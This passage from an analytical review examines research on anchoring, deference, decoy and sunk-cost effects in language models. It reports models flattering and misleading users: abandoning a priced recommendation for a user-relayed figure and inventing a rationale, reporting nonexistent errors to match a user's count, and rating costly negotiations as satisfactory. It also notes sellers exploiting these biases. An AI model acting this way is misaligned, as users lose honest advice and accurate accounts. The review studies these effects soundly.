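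The formula also shows where the defence fails. A random number has no connection to the answer, which amounts to an infinite error variance, so *w* should be zero however little the model knows. Ignorance justifies giving more weight to a number only if the number carries some information. This makes the description of the source more important than the size of the index, as the results show when they are on roughly the same scale:

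| Test | Source of the number, according to the prompt | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| Lou and Sun: GPT-4 | An expert | About 0.45 |
| Yang: GPT and Claude models | Stated as a fact about the passage | 0.82 to 0.94 |
| Yang: Gemini models | Stated as a fact about the passage | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Jhang: Qwen3-8B | A random-number generator | 0.95 |
| Jhang: gpt-oss-120b | A random-number generator | 0.04 |
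| Imperatrice and colleagues: Jev | Two dice | 0.05 |

(Jhang's figures use the logarithmic version of the index. Those for Yang's models and for Jev are the shifts above divided by the differences between the anchors, using averages instead of medians.)

Qwen3-8B's result is the clearest case of bias among these. The questions were about real quantities and the prompt said the number was random, yet the model followed it almost completely. The main reservation is that Jhang included Qwen only for description and planned no formal statistical test of it. The objection doesn't explain Jev's result either, because no belief about the reliability of dice could justify adding even nine days to a shoplifter's sentence. But that effect is small and comes from a single prompt.

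A small pilot by Jhang had a similar result. Each problem asked for the combined rate of two groups and gave all the information needed to calculate it, so the model didn't need an anchor to make up for missing knowledge. GPT-4o-mini's answers were still about 3 percentage points higher after a high irrelevant number than after a low one. The pilot had only four problems in each condition, so this is only weak evidence.

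The formula shows why Lou and Sun's main result doesn't prove bias. Their finding about instructions is harder to dismiss, because a model that still follows a hint after being asked to ignore it has failed to do what the user asked. But that is a different failing from trusting the hint too much, since a request to ignore an expert doesn't make the expert any less likely to be right.

Some evidence also suggests that recent models distinguish between good and bad sources. In a separate experiment, Jhang asked models how likely one of two everyday options was to be better for a person. Labelling an option as the status quo or the default, while explaining that the label was random, often had only a small average effect. A recommendation from an independent adviser who had looked at the person's circumstances moved the answer by more than 5 percentage points in every configuration. A reasonable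 adviser would respond in roughly the same way, but this experiment tested labels and recommendations, not numerical anchors.

The grading results are harder to classify. The earlier scores were random, but the prompt presented them as real, and a low score for an earlier attempt is some evidence about the next one. A model that took the score into account might have been reasoning well. This explanation fits the summary, where the grade followed the earlier score, better than the creative writing, where 1.0 and 3.9 had nearly the same effect even though a 1.0 should count as evidence of weaker work.

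A second grade is meant to catch mistakes in the first, and a grader that defers to the first will miss some of them. In the test on marketing messages, the full template cut corrections roughly in half. Developers of grading systems can avoid the problem by leaving the old score or category out of the prompt, whether the deference is a bias or a reasonable response.

Yang's error counts are also hard to interpret, because the user claims that "this text has exactly six errors", and asking the model to find them is close to ordering it to report six. Yang accepts that the experiment can't separate anchoring from obedience. Repeating it with a number that the prompt attributes to a random-number generator would help to do so. But the user's mistaken count doesn't justify reporting spaces that aren't there. The model has the whole passage and can check it, so at least the invented errors are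 mistakes on either explanation.

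## Do reference prices and suggested prices change what a model recommends?

A suggested price can move a model's price recommendation by several dollars on a $60 product. If the suggestion comes after the model has answered, the model can switch to the suggested price. There is much less evidence about reference prices, such as a crossed-out "was $80". A price usually carries some information, unlike a random number, so part of any shift may be sensible.

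### A price suggested before the model answers

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) covers more than 350,000 recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model played a senior pricing strategist and set a launch price for a premium cotton T-shirt. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin and competitors' prices, which ranged from $40 to $95 for comparable shirts. Without a suggested price, Claude's median recommendation was $65 and GPT's was $58.

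The researchers varied the suggested price, its source, its timing and the amount of detail in the brief. The eight suggested prices ranged from $10, which is below cost, to an absurd $1,000. One matched the model's own median, and four were about 20% or 55% above or below it. The source was an intern, a colleague, the user's manager, a consulting firm, McKinsey, an unnamed "previous analysis" or another language model. The suggestion came either before the model's first answer or afterwards, as a challenge to it.

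| Suggested price (Claude / GPT) | Average shift if suggested first: Claude | Average shift if suggested first: GPT | Adopted exactly after one challenge: Claude | Adopted exactly after one challenge: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | −$0.91 | −$5.26 | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | −$4.35 | −$8.30 | 83.5% | 0% |
| $52 / $47 | −$5.38 | −$4.51 | 99.6% | 25.9% |
| $65 / $58 | +$0.49 | +$3.55 | 99.8% | 65.6% |
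| $78 / $70 | +$6.41 | +$11.42 | 97.5% | 32.1% |
| $100 / $90 | +$5.40 | +$17.76 | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| $160 | +$5.20 | +$12.74 | 12.6% | 0% |
| $1,000 | +$0.48 | +$5.55 | 0% | 0% |

When the suggestion came first, both models gave less weight to implausible prices. Claude's average recommendation was $11.79 higher when the suggestion was $78 than when it was $52, an anchoring index of 0.45 (using averages instead of medians). The index was only 0.14 for suggestions of $30 and $100, and 0.04 for $10 and $160. GPT's indices were 0.69, 0.41 and 0.12. If the models had given every suggestion the same weight, the index would have stayed the same, so they seem to have checked the suggestions against the brief. GPT did so less thoroughly, since it still added $5.55 when the suggestion was $1,000.

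Claude also gave more weight to credible sources. A suggestion of $52 lowered its average price by $2.66 if it came from an intern and by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey. The unnamed "previous analysis" had nearly as much influence as McKinsey. GPT's pattern was less regular. A suggestion of $70 raised its price by $11 to $12 for all seven sources, but a suggestion of $90 raised it by $13 if it came from an intern and by $21 if it came from McKinsey.

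Anchoring can't explain one of GPT's results. When an intern suggested $58, which was GPT's own median price, GPT's average recommendation rose from $56.97 to $63.04, past the suggested price. Perhaps GPT treated an intern's figure as too low, or perhaps any mention of a suggestion raised its recommendation. If so, some of the $11 increase when the suggestion was $70 may have the same cause. The experiment did not include a prompt that mentioned the intern but no price, which would help to settle this.

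An adviser with worse information should give more weight to other people's. Cohen and Hage-Youssef tested this by replacing exact costs and margins with ranges, or by leaving out the target margin and the customer acquisition cost. They concluded that the effects hardly changed, though the index rose slightly, as that reasoning would suggest, from 0.45 to about 0.5 for Claude and from 0.69 to between 0.75 and 0.78 for GPT.

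These averages are precise because the sample is very large, but they come from one T-shirt and are a poor guide to other products. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable. It showed almost no sensitivity to the suggested price or the source, so the two remaining models may make the effect look more widespread than it is.

### What one "Are you sure?" did

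In the other half of the experiment, the model gave its price first. The user then asked, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and passed on the suggestion with its source.

Claude usually accepted the suggested price. It switched to exactly $100 in 63.6% of conversations, though it had chosen $100 in only 0.1% of runs when the same suggestion came first. If it didn't accept the suggestion, the user repeated the challenge up to four more times, and by the end Claude had accepted $160 in 83.4% of conversations. In one of these, it first recommended $48, calling it a competitive launch price. When told that an intern had suggested $160, it switched to $160 and reclassified the shirt as a luxury product to justify the change. It accepted prices below cost much less often, agreeing to $10 in only 13% of conversations, and it never accepted $1,000.

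GPT's answers were harder to change. Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge shifted both models more than an early suggestion did, but for GPT this is true only of exact matches with the suggested price. At $70, these rose from 7.0% with an early suggestion to 32.1% with a challenge. GPT's average price moved by only about $3.85 after a challenge, compared with $11.42 after an early suggestion. At $90, it moved by $1.77 and $17.76 respectively. Once GPT had given an answer, it usually kept it, though in a minority of cases it reversed completely.

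"Are you sure?" never appeared without a price and a source, so the experiment can't show what the question does by itself.

### Anchoring or deference?

A model might move towards a suggested price because seeing the number shifts its estimate (anchoring), because the user seems to want a different answer (deference), or because it treats the suggestion as evidence.

The shifts in Claude's recommendations after an early price suggestion are consistent with either anchoring or treating the suggestion as evidence. Claude mostly moved only part of the way toward the suggested price, and it moved less when the price was absurd. Anchoring alone can't explain why Claude moved three times as far when the same number came from McKinsey as when it came from an intern.

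Claude's behaviour after a challenge looks much more like deference. The challenge contained the same facts as the early suggestion, yet the share of answers at exactly $78 rose from 14.8% to 97.5%. At the higher prices, its answers also split into two groups, one at the suggested price and one near its original answer, whereas anchoring usually produces answers in between. The source almost stopped mattering at plausible prices, though a model that was weighing evidence should have kept distinguishing between sources. At $78, Claude gave in to an intern 94.8% of the time and to McKinsey 99.8%.

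The best defence of Claude is that an objection is some evidence, though weak, since a user who has read the reasoning may know something the brief left out. That could justify a smaller revision, but it hardly justifies switching to the intern's exact figure in nearly every conversation. Two further follow-ups would separate the explanations better: asking "Are you sure?" without giving a number, and giving a random number without objecting.

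### Putting a price on a seller's cue

A seller can try to sway a shopping assistant by adding a sentence to the product page. To measure the effect of such a cue, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave models pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added the cue to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the cue's price-equivalent.

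Suppose two pairs of headphones cost $130 each and one carries a best-seller claim. The model always picks that one at equal prices, but only 62% of the time when it costs 12% more and 44% of the time when it costs 18% more. A straight line between the last two points reaches 50% at

12 + (18 − 12) × (62 − 50) ÷ (62 − 44) = 16

The claim is therefore worth 16% of the price, or about $21. Position bias could distort this estimate, so the researchers showed the cued product first in exactly half of the trials and put the cue on each product equally often.

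The audit, from October 2026, covers 113,472 trials with seven text models, and the researchers also tested Jev, the model from the dice experiment. GPT-4o had the fullest set of tests:

| Sentence added to the product | Headphones: worth, % of price | Coffee machines: worth, % of price |
|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 15.0 |
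| #1 best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts / coffee experts | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| A serial number is printed on the housing | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it (other product: 1 out of 10 returns it) | 22.3 | Over 26 |
| Rated 4.8 out of 5 (other product: 9.6 out of 10) | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Chosen by 25% of shoppers (other product: 1 in 4) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

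The sentence about the serial number shows why the price difference needed to cancel an effect is more informative than a choice rate. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the headphones with that sentence 99% of the time, almost as often as the ones with the best-seller claim, but a 2% price difference was enough to cancel the effect.

Best-seller claims and expert recommendations may carry real information, so it is reasonable for a model to give them some weight. But saying that nine in ten buyers keep a product gives the same information as saying that one in ten returns it, so a model has no such reason to treat the two differently. For GPT-4o, this gain/loss framing was worth about 22% of the price, or $29 on a $130 pair of headphones, while changing the format of a number had no effect.

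At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the "keep" version only 72% of the time, less often than it chose a product that was nearly out of stock. The 22% price-equivalent is high because that share fell slowly as the price rose. With no cues, GPT-4o almost never chose the more expensive of two identical products, so the two sentences seem to have made it less sensitive to price. In a smaller rerun with four wordings of the question, the price-equivalent was between 14% and 19%.

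The effect also varied between models. It was equivalent to a price difference of 9.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 7.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.6% for GPT-4o mini, and zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Jev. Amazon's Nova Micro still preferred the "keep" version at more than double the price, but it barely reacted to price even without a cue. Price-equivalents can't rank models by gullibility because they depend on a model's sensitivity to price as well as to the cue. Each figure also rests on only six pairs of products. Among the headphones, the price-equivalent of the strong best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26%, depending on the pair.

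None of the cues was a former price or a list price. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research*, an article in Harvard Business Review, did include crossed-out prices among eight promotional devices that they tested on four models. The effects were inconsistent or negative. According to Global Retail Alliance, two of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini) and two from Google (the Flash Lite and Pro versions of Gemini 2.5), and each had to choose from a grid of products. If the former price had worked as an anchor, it should have made the current price look like a bargain and raised sales. (Models that browse whole shopping sites do respond to prices and labels, as *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found.)

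### Opening offers in a negotiation

In a negotiation, the reference price is the other side's first offer. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, had one model sell to another, using 161 items from a Craigslist bargaining dataset. Buyer and seller each had a target price. In two of the three versions, the researchers told the seller to open above its target, and in one of those they also warned the buyer about this tactic. They ran 322 negotiations per version.

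A high opening offer from the seller raised the agreed price for all four ordinary models. The increase, as a share of the gap between the buyer's and seller's target prices, was about 26% for GPT-4o, 29% for Qwen2.5, 38% for GPT-4 and 44% for Llama 3. Takenami and colleagues report these results on a utility scale, in which one unit is 70% of the gap. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, the seller's target was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. They settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at its target, and at $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

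Warning the buyer undid about a sixth of the loss for GPT-4o and about half for Qwen2.5. Buyers that had paid more didn't report being much less satisfied in a questionnaire afterwards, and GPT-4o's and Llama 3's ratings rose slightly. A user who asks such a model how the negotiation went may therefore hear that it went well.

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less susceptible, but only one of the two they tested bears this out without a warning. They compared each reasoning model with an ordinary one facing the same seller:

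| Buyer | Utility lost when the seller opened high | Utility lost when the buyer was also warned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ (reasoning, built on Qwen2.5) | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o (ordinary) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Without a warning about the tactic, o1 lost as much as GPT-4o, though it got better prices in every version. Its long chain of reasoning seems to have helped against the tactic only when it was warned. QwQ resisted better both with and without the warning, and the warning removed its loss. All of these models are now old, so the comparison is better evidence of what reasoning can do than of how current systems behave.

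A higher final price doesn't prove that the opening offer distorted the buyer's idea of what the item was worth. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) also found that final prices rose with the seller's first proposal, and that both sides tended to offer the midpoint of the last two proposals. If they follow that rule exactly, the price settles at

(seller's first offer + 2 × buyer's first offer) ÷ 3

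Every extra $3 in the seller's opening offer then adds $1 to the agreed price, even if the buyer's valuation never changes, because the mistake is in the buyer's bargaining rule. In the apartment example, the opening offer rose by $200 and the agreed price by $300, which is more than this rule or ordinary anchoring could produce. Some of that increase may be chance, but a seller told to open high may also concede less later.

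Opening offers can also reveal private information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that first offers in supply contract negotiations were correlated with the final terms, more strongly when the buyer opened. The buyer's offers, unlike the seller's, varied with the buyer's private circumstances, so part of the stronger correlation may reflect what the seller learned from those offers.

### Do a user's past choices act as a reference point?

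A shopping or travel assistant may know what its user paid before, and those past prices could set a standard for the next purchase. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, a study first released in February 2026, asked models to choose between two hotel rooms on a user's behalf. There were 240 pairs, which differed in view, floor, access to the hotel's club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices and calculated

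willingness to pay for a feature = weight of the feature ÷ weight of a one-dollar saving

With no information about the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro valued club access at HK$849 a night, GPT-4o at HK$1,349 and Llama 3.3 70B at HK$1,874. Guests in an earlier study of a Hong Kong hotel valued it at HK$437. All three models valued a harbour view less than the guests did. The models' valuations of club access fell by almost half when the prompt left out the club's breakfasts and evening cocktails. Restating the prices in US dollars made every number about eight times smaller but left most valuations worth roughly the same.

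The user's past choices had a larger effect. After three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room, willingness to pay for club access rose to 6.4 times its earlier level for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and 10 times for Gemini. Gemini's figure was then about HK$8,500, while the most expensive room cost HK$3,200, which means that price had almost stopped affecting its choices. Three examples of the user choosing the cheaper room generally lowered the valuations. A single such example lowered them for Llama and Gemini but raised nearly all of GPT-4o's.

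Some of this is reasonable inference rather than a framing effect. Someone who has taken the more expensive room three times probably cares less about price, and a good assistant should take that into account. But the adjustment looks too large, since three choices are weak evidence that a guest would pay thousands of dollars for breakfast and cocktails.

The experiment also can't show whether the past prices acted as a reference point, because it varied whether the user had picked the cheaper or the more expensive room. To isolate the effect of price, the examples would have to show the same preference at two price levels. For instance, one user might have taken the cheaper of two rooms at around HK$1,700, and another the cheaper of two rooms at around HK$3,000. If the assistant then chose a more expensive room for the second user, it could have either anchored on the old prices or sensibly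 inferred a bigger budget.

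## Does adding a decoy option change the model's choice?

Several models from 2022 to 2024 chose an option more often when a decoy made it look better. The size of the effect depended on the model, which option the decoy was meant to favor, and the decoy's exact design. In some tests, adding the decoy made models choose that option less often. There is little evidence on models released in 2026.

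Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, used a decoy set that is easy to check by hand. The model had to hire a nurse, and the prompt said that two kinds of experience mattered equally:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| B (competitor) | 6 years | 3 years | 9 years |
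| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |

A has one more year than C in both columns, so there is no reason to prefer C to A. B has four more years than C in decision-making but two fewer in patient care, so B is better than C only when both columns are weighed together.

A and B are tied, so a model that picks A because of the decoy, C, has not chosen a worse nurse. But A's chances then depend on who else applied. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit this by submitting a second, fake CV slightly weaker than their own. An outdated CV still in the database could have the same effect by accident.

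### Early results, 2023 and 2024

In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning. The models chose between frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each with a price and a quality rating, and the prompts covered every order of the options. The scores below are changes in the target's share of all answers when the prompt included a decoy:

| Model | Expensive target | Cheaper target |
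|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (untuned) | −15 points | −17 points |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003, tuned) | −2 | +8 |
| T5 (untuned) | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 (tuned) | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B (untuned) | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct (tuned) | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 (tuned) | +38 | +5 |

The tuned model scored higher than its untuned counterpart in five of the six possible comparisons, and Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning amplifies the bias. For GPT-3, however, some of the rise to +8 may mean only that the tuned model had begun to take the options' content into account. The untuned model almost always picked the last option, whatever it was. With balanced orders, such a model chooses the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, so its score should be about −17, which is close to GPT-3's actual score.

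Flan-T5's result of −18 is also misleading. The model chose the expensive target almost every time without a decoy, so adding one could barely raise the target's share. Sometimes the model switched to the decoy, which was even more expensive.

GPT-4's 38 points is about four times the average effect that Huber and colleagues found in students. Its effect for cheaper targets was too small to rule out chance. This could happen if GPT-4 already preferred the cheaper product, which would leave the expensive one much more room to gain. (GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so its prompts began with an unrelated example, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt.)

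Valkanova and Yordanov found a more consistent pattern in hiring decisions. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on six jobs, presenting the candidates in all six possible orders. Adding the decoy raised the target candidate's share of all answers for every job with GPT-3.5 and for five of the six with GPT-4 Turbo, though the average effect was larger with GPT-4 Turbo. These increases violate regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot increase an existing option's share.

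They then gave the decoy every possible combination of qualifications. A decoy that was worse than A on both counts generally helped A, and one that was worse than B on both counts generally helped B, but one that was worse than both candidates made little difference. This is stronger evidence than the average effect because it shows that the models responded to how the decoy compared with the other candidates, not just to a longer list.

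The most effective position for a decoy depended on the kind of qualification. For years of experience, the effect was strongest when the target was ahead of the decoy on both counts. For academic degrees, it was strongest when the decoy and the target had the same degree. GPT-4 Turbo, which had shown no significant effect for mechanical engineers, showed one when the degrees matched. Candidates who were better than the target but could not be hired because they had no work permit also tended to raise the target's chances of being chosen, though less consistently.

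The decoy's gender also affected GPT-3.5's choices. When "their" was changed to "his" or "her", the decoy worked only if it had the same gender as the target. In two of the jobs, adding a weaker male candidate lowered a woman's chances. GPT-4 Turbo showed no significant difference on average, but its results varied by job.

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried a warning that explained the decoy effect, gave an example and suggested ways to avoid it. The warning didn't significantly change the average effect in either model, but with only six jobs, the test could have missed a moderate improvement. Its results were inconsistent for GPT-4 Turbo, where it reduced or reversed the decoy effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for the other jobs.

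### Decoys among medical web pages

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, used text decoys instead of numerical ones. Nine models and 540 people rated the credibility of web pages about three COVID-19 treatment questions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The target was a page of misinformation, and the decoy was a more obviously false page on the same subtopic. In the control version, a random page replaced the decoy.

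Each session had four searches. In one version of the experiment, the model could see its ratings from earlier searches, as a person would remember theirs. In the other, it judged each search separately.

Liu and He report that decoy effects were common in the first version and much rarer in the second. Their tables need some care, because the averages for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku in the first version largely duplicate figures for Llama 3 70B and often contradict the test results beside them. Leaving those two models out gives 21 comparisons (seven models and three questions):

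| Effect of the decoy on the misinformation's rating | Model could see its earlier ratings | Each search separate |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly higher | 12 | 5 |
| No significant change | 6 | 10 |
| Significantly lower | 3 | 6 |

The decoy lowered the target's credibility about as often as it raised it when the earlier ratings were left out. When they were included, GPT-4o rated the misinformation 0.3 to 0.5 points higher on all three questions. Seeing its earlier ratings may have led the model to repeat an early shift in later searches, in which case the increase partly reflects consistency.

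The result may also be an ordinary contrast effect. The random pages were often credible, so the target appeared beside a good page in the control version and a bad one in the decoy version. Huber and colleagues' design avoids this problem by adding the decoy to an unchanged pair of options.

The human participants showed no significant decoy effect on any of the three questions when Liu and He included all sessions. Of 12 comparisons within subgroups, such as participants who had opened the decoy first, three showed a significant decoy effect and one showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Liu and He conclude that models are more broadly vulnerable than people. That may be true, but one model's repeated answers vary less than answers from different people, so an effect in a model reaches significance more easily.

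### Newer tests

By 2025, researchers were looking at decoys alongside related effects. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for four of them:

- **Attraction**, the classic decoy effect, in which the target gains.
- **Repulsion**, in which the decoy drives choices away from the target.
- **Similarity**, in which a new option takes its share mainly from the options most like it.
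- **Compromise**, in which an option gains because a new, more extreme one leaves it in the middle.

The models showed all four effects, although the positions that produced each effect differed somewhat from those in people. Because attraction and repulsion are opposites, a seller who adds an inferior product cannot assume it will help the product beside it.

Xie and colleagues also asked models for suggestions and for lists of pros and cons, which are closer to what people usually want from a chatbot. The models' responses to these requests depended on the other options too. A decoy can therefore still influence users who ask only for pros and cons and plan to make the decision themselves.

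The clearest null result comes from models imitating individual people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and asked it to predict that person's choices. For the decoy test, 501 people and the model's imitations of them chose among printers, televisions and phone plans. The researchers wrote all the items for the study, so the model could not have seen them in training.

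People showed a small attraction effect, equivalent to raising the target's share of choices from 50% to about 59%. The imitations showed no significant effect, and the estimate was slightly negative. Adding an extreme option, which should have made the target a compromise, made the imitations significantly less likely to choose the target but had no overall effect on people's choices.

Peng and colleagues describe the imitations as too rational to reproduce human behaviour. But the imitations also chose the target far more often than people did overall, a difference large enough to turn a 50% share into about 94%. Because they chose the target so often, a decoy could raise its share only slightly but could lower it a lot, as with Flan-T5. The result shows that GPT-4.1 predicted these people's choices poorly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a decoy would sway the model in a closer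 decision.

The same project gives some reason to distrust familiar test items. The imitations showed a strong default effect on a well-known question about organ donation, but no significant effect on a less familiar question about green energy, where people showed a large one. Itzhak and colleagues used new prices, but their pairs of prices and quality ratings closely resemble those in the 1982 experiment, so some of the early decoy results may partly reflect models recalling the textbook example.

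The closest test from 2026 used Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked Jev to sort short texts, such as messages from bank customers, into categories. They first offered it the correct category and the most plausible wrong one, then added a third.

In an analysis that Rajput and colleagues preregistered, adding a third category that resembled the wrong one raised Jev's odds of the correct category against the wrong one by about 10%. This is the similarity effect, in which an added option takes probability from the option it resembles. An attraction effect would have lowered those odds. Adding a category that resembled the correct one had no detectable effect on them.

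Adding even a category from an unrelated field, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically raised or lowered the odds by more than 20%. Qwen3.5-4B, a small untuned language model used for comparison, was much less stable. Asking Jev a separate yes/no question about each category removed the dependence on the list, but Jev then chose the correct category 8.7 percentage points less often.

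These results show that an irrelevant option can still affect a 2026 model, but a category that resembles another is not a decoy like candidate C, which is clearly worse than A. Apparently, no published study has tested classic price-and-quality decoys on the leading models of 2026. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tests reasoning models for six biases, but not for the decoy effect. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) studies product choices and finds that the average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested a treat instead of a practical purchase. But that cue gives the model information about what the buyer wants, which a decoy does not.

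### How solid is the effect in people?

Comparisons with people assume that the decoy effect is well established in humans, but this is disputed. Valkanova and Yordanov note that Frederick and colleagues reported failures to replicate it in 2014, as did Yang and Lynn. The effect is fairly reliable when the options are presented as rows of numbers, but it often disappears when people see pictures or ordinary descriptions. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that the effect is reproducible if experimenters keep the main features of the original design.

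The decoy effect may be real in the laboratory and still rare in shops, so both sides can be right. The effect doesn't always require numbers, since a 1999 experiment by Slaughter and colleagues found it when people judged job candidates on video. Liu and He's results, from participants who read whole web pages, fit the sceptical view better.

The dispute matters less for some uses of models than for people. A shopper sees photographs and reviews, but a shopping assistant may receive the same products as a list of prices and ratings, the format in which human decoy effects are most reliable. An assistant that reads full CVs or long reviews is working with material less like that used in the experiments.

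### Can a market simulation borrow the 2023 result?

Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which an AI agent shops for consumers while sellers and the platform learn to exploit its biases. The agent is a formula and not an actual language model. It gives each product a score for quality and price, adds bonuses for various biases, and chooses product *i* with probability

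Pr(*i*) = exp(score of *i*) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all products

A decoy adds 0.4 to its target's score. Affonso calls this a conservative estimate, citing Itzhak and colleagues as well as research on people.

In a choice between two otherwise equal products, a bonus of 0.4 raises the target's share from 50% to about 60%. That is close to the average 9-point gain that Huber and colleagues found among students, but it does not summarize the 2023 results for language models. Starting from 50%, matching GPT-4's 38-point gain for expensive targets would take a bonus of about 2.0, and matching its 5-point gain for cheaper targets would take about 0.2. Matching the results of several other models would take a negative bonus.

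The decoy's effect is also large compared with the other factors in the agent's choice. The full difference in quality between the best and worst sellers changes the agent's score by only about 0.1, and a decoy changes it by nearly four times as much.

The assumption is not justified for current models. The 2023 study used models now several generations old, newer results include null effects and reversals, and no single bonus fits even GPT-4. A range that included zero and negative values would reflect the evidence more fairly.

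Affonso's main conclusion does not depend on this choice. With all the biases active, consumers lost 37.1% of their surplus (the quality of what they bought minus its price). The agent's preference for products near the top of the list reduced surplus by 29.4% on its own, while decoys alone raised it by 0.7%. Even with a bonus that may be too high, the simulation therefore gives no evidence that decoys harm people who use shopping agents.

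## Do models keep investing because of what has already been spent?

In short business cases, past spending mostly doesn't make models keep investing. If an earlier investment has done badly, a model usually moves the money elsewhere, and it matters little whether the model made that investment itself. Researchers have seen much stronger persistence when they gave a model a personal stake in the failing project, had two copies of it decide together, or let it build up a long history of its own choices. But those changes also introduced influences other than past spending.

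### A model alone with Staw's task

Barkett and colleagues gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and varied the task across four studies with 6,500 trials in total. In the first study, the model played Staw's financial executive. In half of the 2,000 trials, it read ten years of financial data and chose whether the consumer or industrial products division would receive the first $10 million. It was then told that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. In the other half, a predecessor had already made the choice.

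The table gives the average amount, out of the $20 million in the second round, that went to the division that had received the first investment:

| Who made the first investment | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

How much the model gave a division depended almost entirely on the division's results. After bad results, it gave about half a million dollars less to a division it had chosen itself than to one it had not, a small difference in the opposite direction to the one Staw found. Responsibility for the choice may not have caused this difference, because only the version with responsibility included the warning about the model's job.

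The study doesn't test sunk costs directly, because the predecessor's $10 million can't be recovered any more than the model's own can, and every version included an earlier investment. A rough check is still possible if we assume the good and bad results were mirror images. A model that ignored the first investment would then give the originally funded division $10 million on average. The actual average was $9.61 million, so there is no sign that o4-mini favoured a division for having received money before.

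Barkett and colleagues suggest that models may be more rational than people in decisions like this one. But the human benchmark is uncertain, because FORRT's replication record, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one repeat of Staw's experiment with mixed results and one that failed. The prompts also kept the dates of Staw's case, 1967 and 1972, so o4-mini may have recognised the experiment.

The escalation test in Malberg and colleagues' battery of 30 biases also varies who made the earlier decision. One version of each prompt attributes that decision to the model, and the other attributes it to someone else. The model answers both on an 11-step percentage scale. The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, so it runs from −1 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.12, about what a model would score by committing 50% to someone else's project and 57% to its own. Its anchoring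 score on the same scale was 0.60.

Across all 20 models, escalation ranked only 21st of the 30 biases. Two related biases, status quo bias and the disposition effect (a tendency to hold on to losing investments), had strongly negative average scores, which Malberg and colleagues read as a preference for change. These results fit o4-mini's behaviour, but the test is a weak version of Staw's because the models never made the earlier decision and only read that they had.

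### What counted as support in the adviser study

In Barkett and colleagues' second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. The vice president now proposed either to put the new $20 million into the same division or to move it to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model "supported escalation" in 500 trials of each kind:

| Division's results | Vice president's proposal | Support |
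|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest in the division | 5.6% |
| Good | Move the money to the other division | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest in the division | 0.0% |
| Bad | Move the money to the other division | 12.6% |

These figures make little sense if support means agreeing with the vice president. On that reading, the model would have endorsed taking money away from a successful division 85.8% of the time, even though it gave such a division about $14 million of the $20 million when it decided alone. It would also have rejected both proposals in nearly every trial after bad results.

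Support may mean recommending the division that received the first investment. If so, the 85.8% looks like sensible resistance to a bad plan, but the 5.6% is hard to explain, because the adviser would be abandoning a successful division just when the vice president wanted to fund it.

All four figures become plausible if support has this second meaning and the labels for the two proposals were swapped. The model would then have backed a successful division 85.8% of the time when the vice president wanted to reinvest, and 5.6% when the vice president wanted to move the money. For a failing division, the rates would be 12.6% and 0%. This is a guess, but it would change the study's lesson considerably, because the model would have followed the vice president even when that meant abandoning a successful division. Barkett and colleagues repeat the odd pattern in their text but don't explain it.

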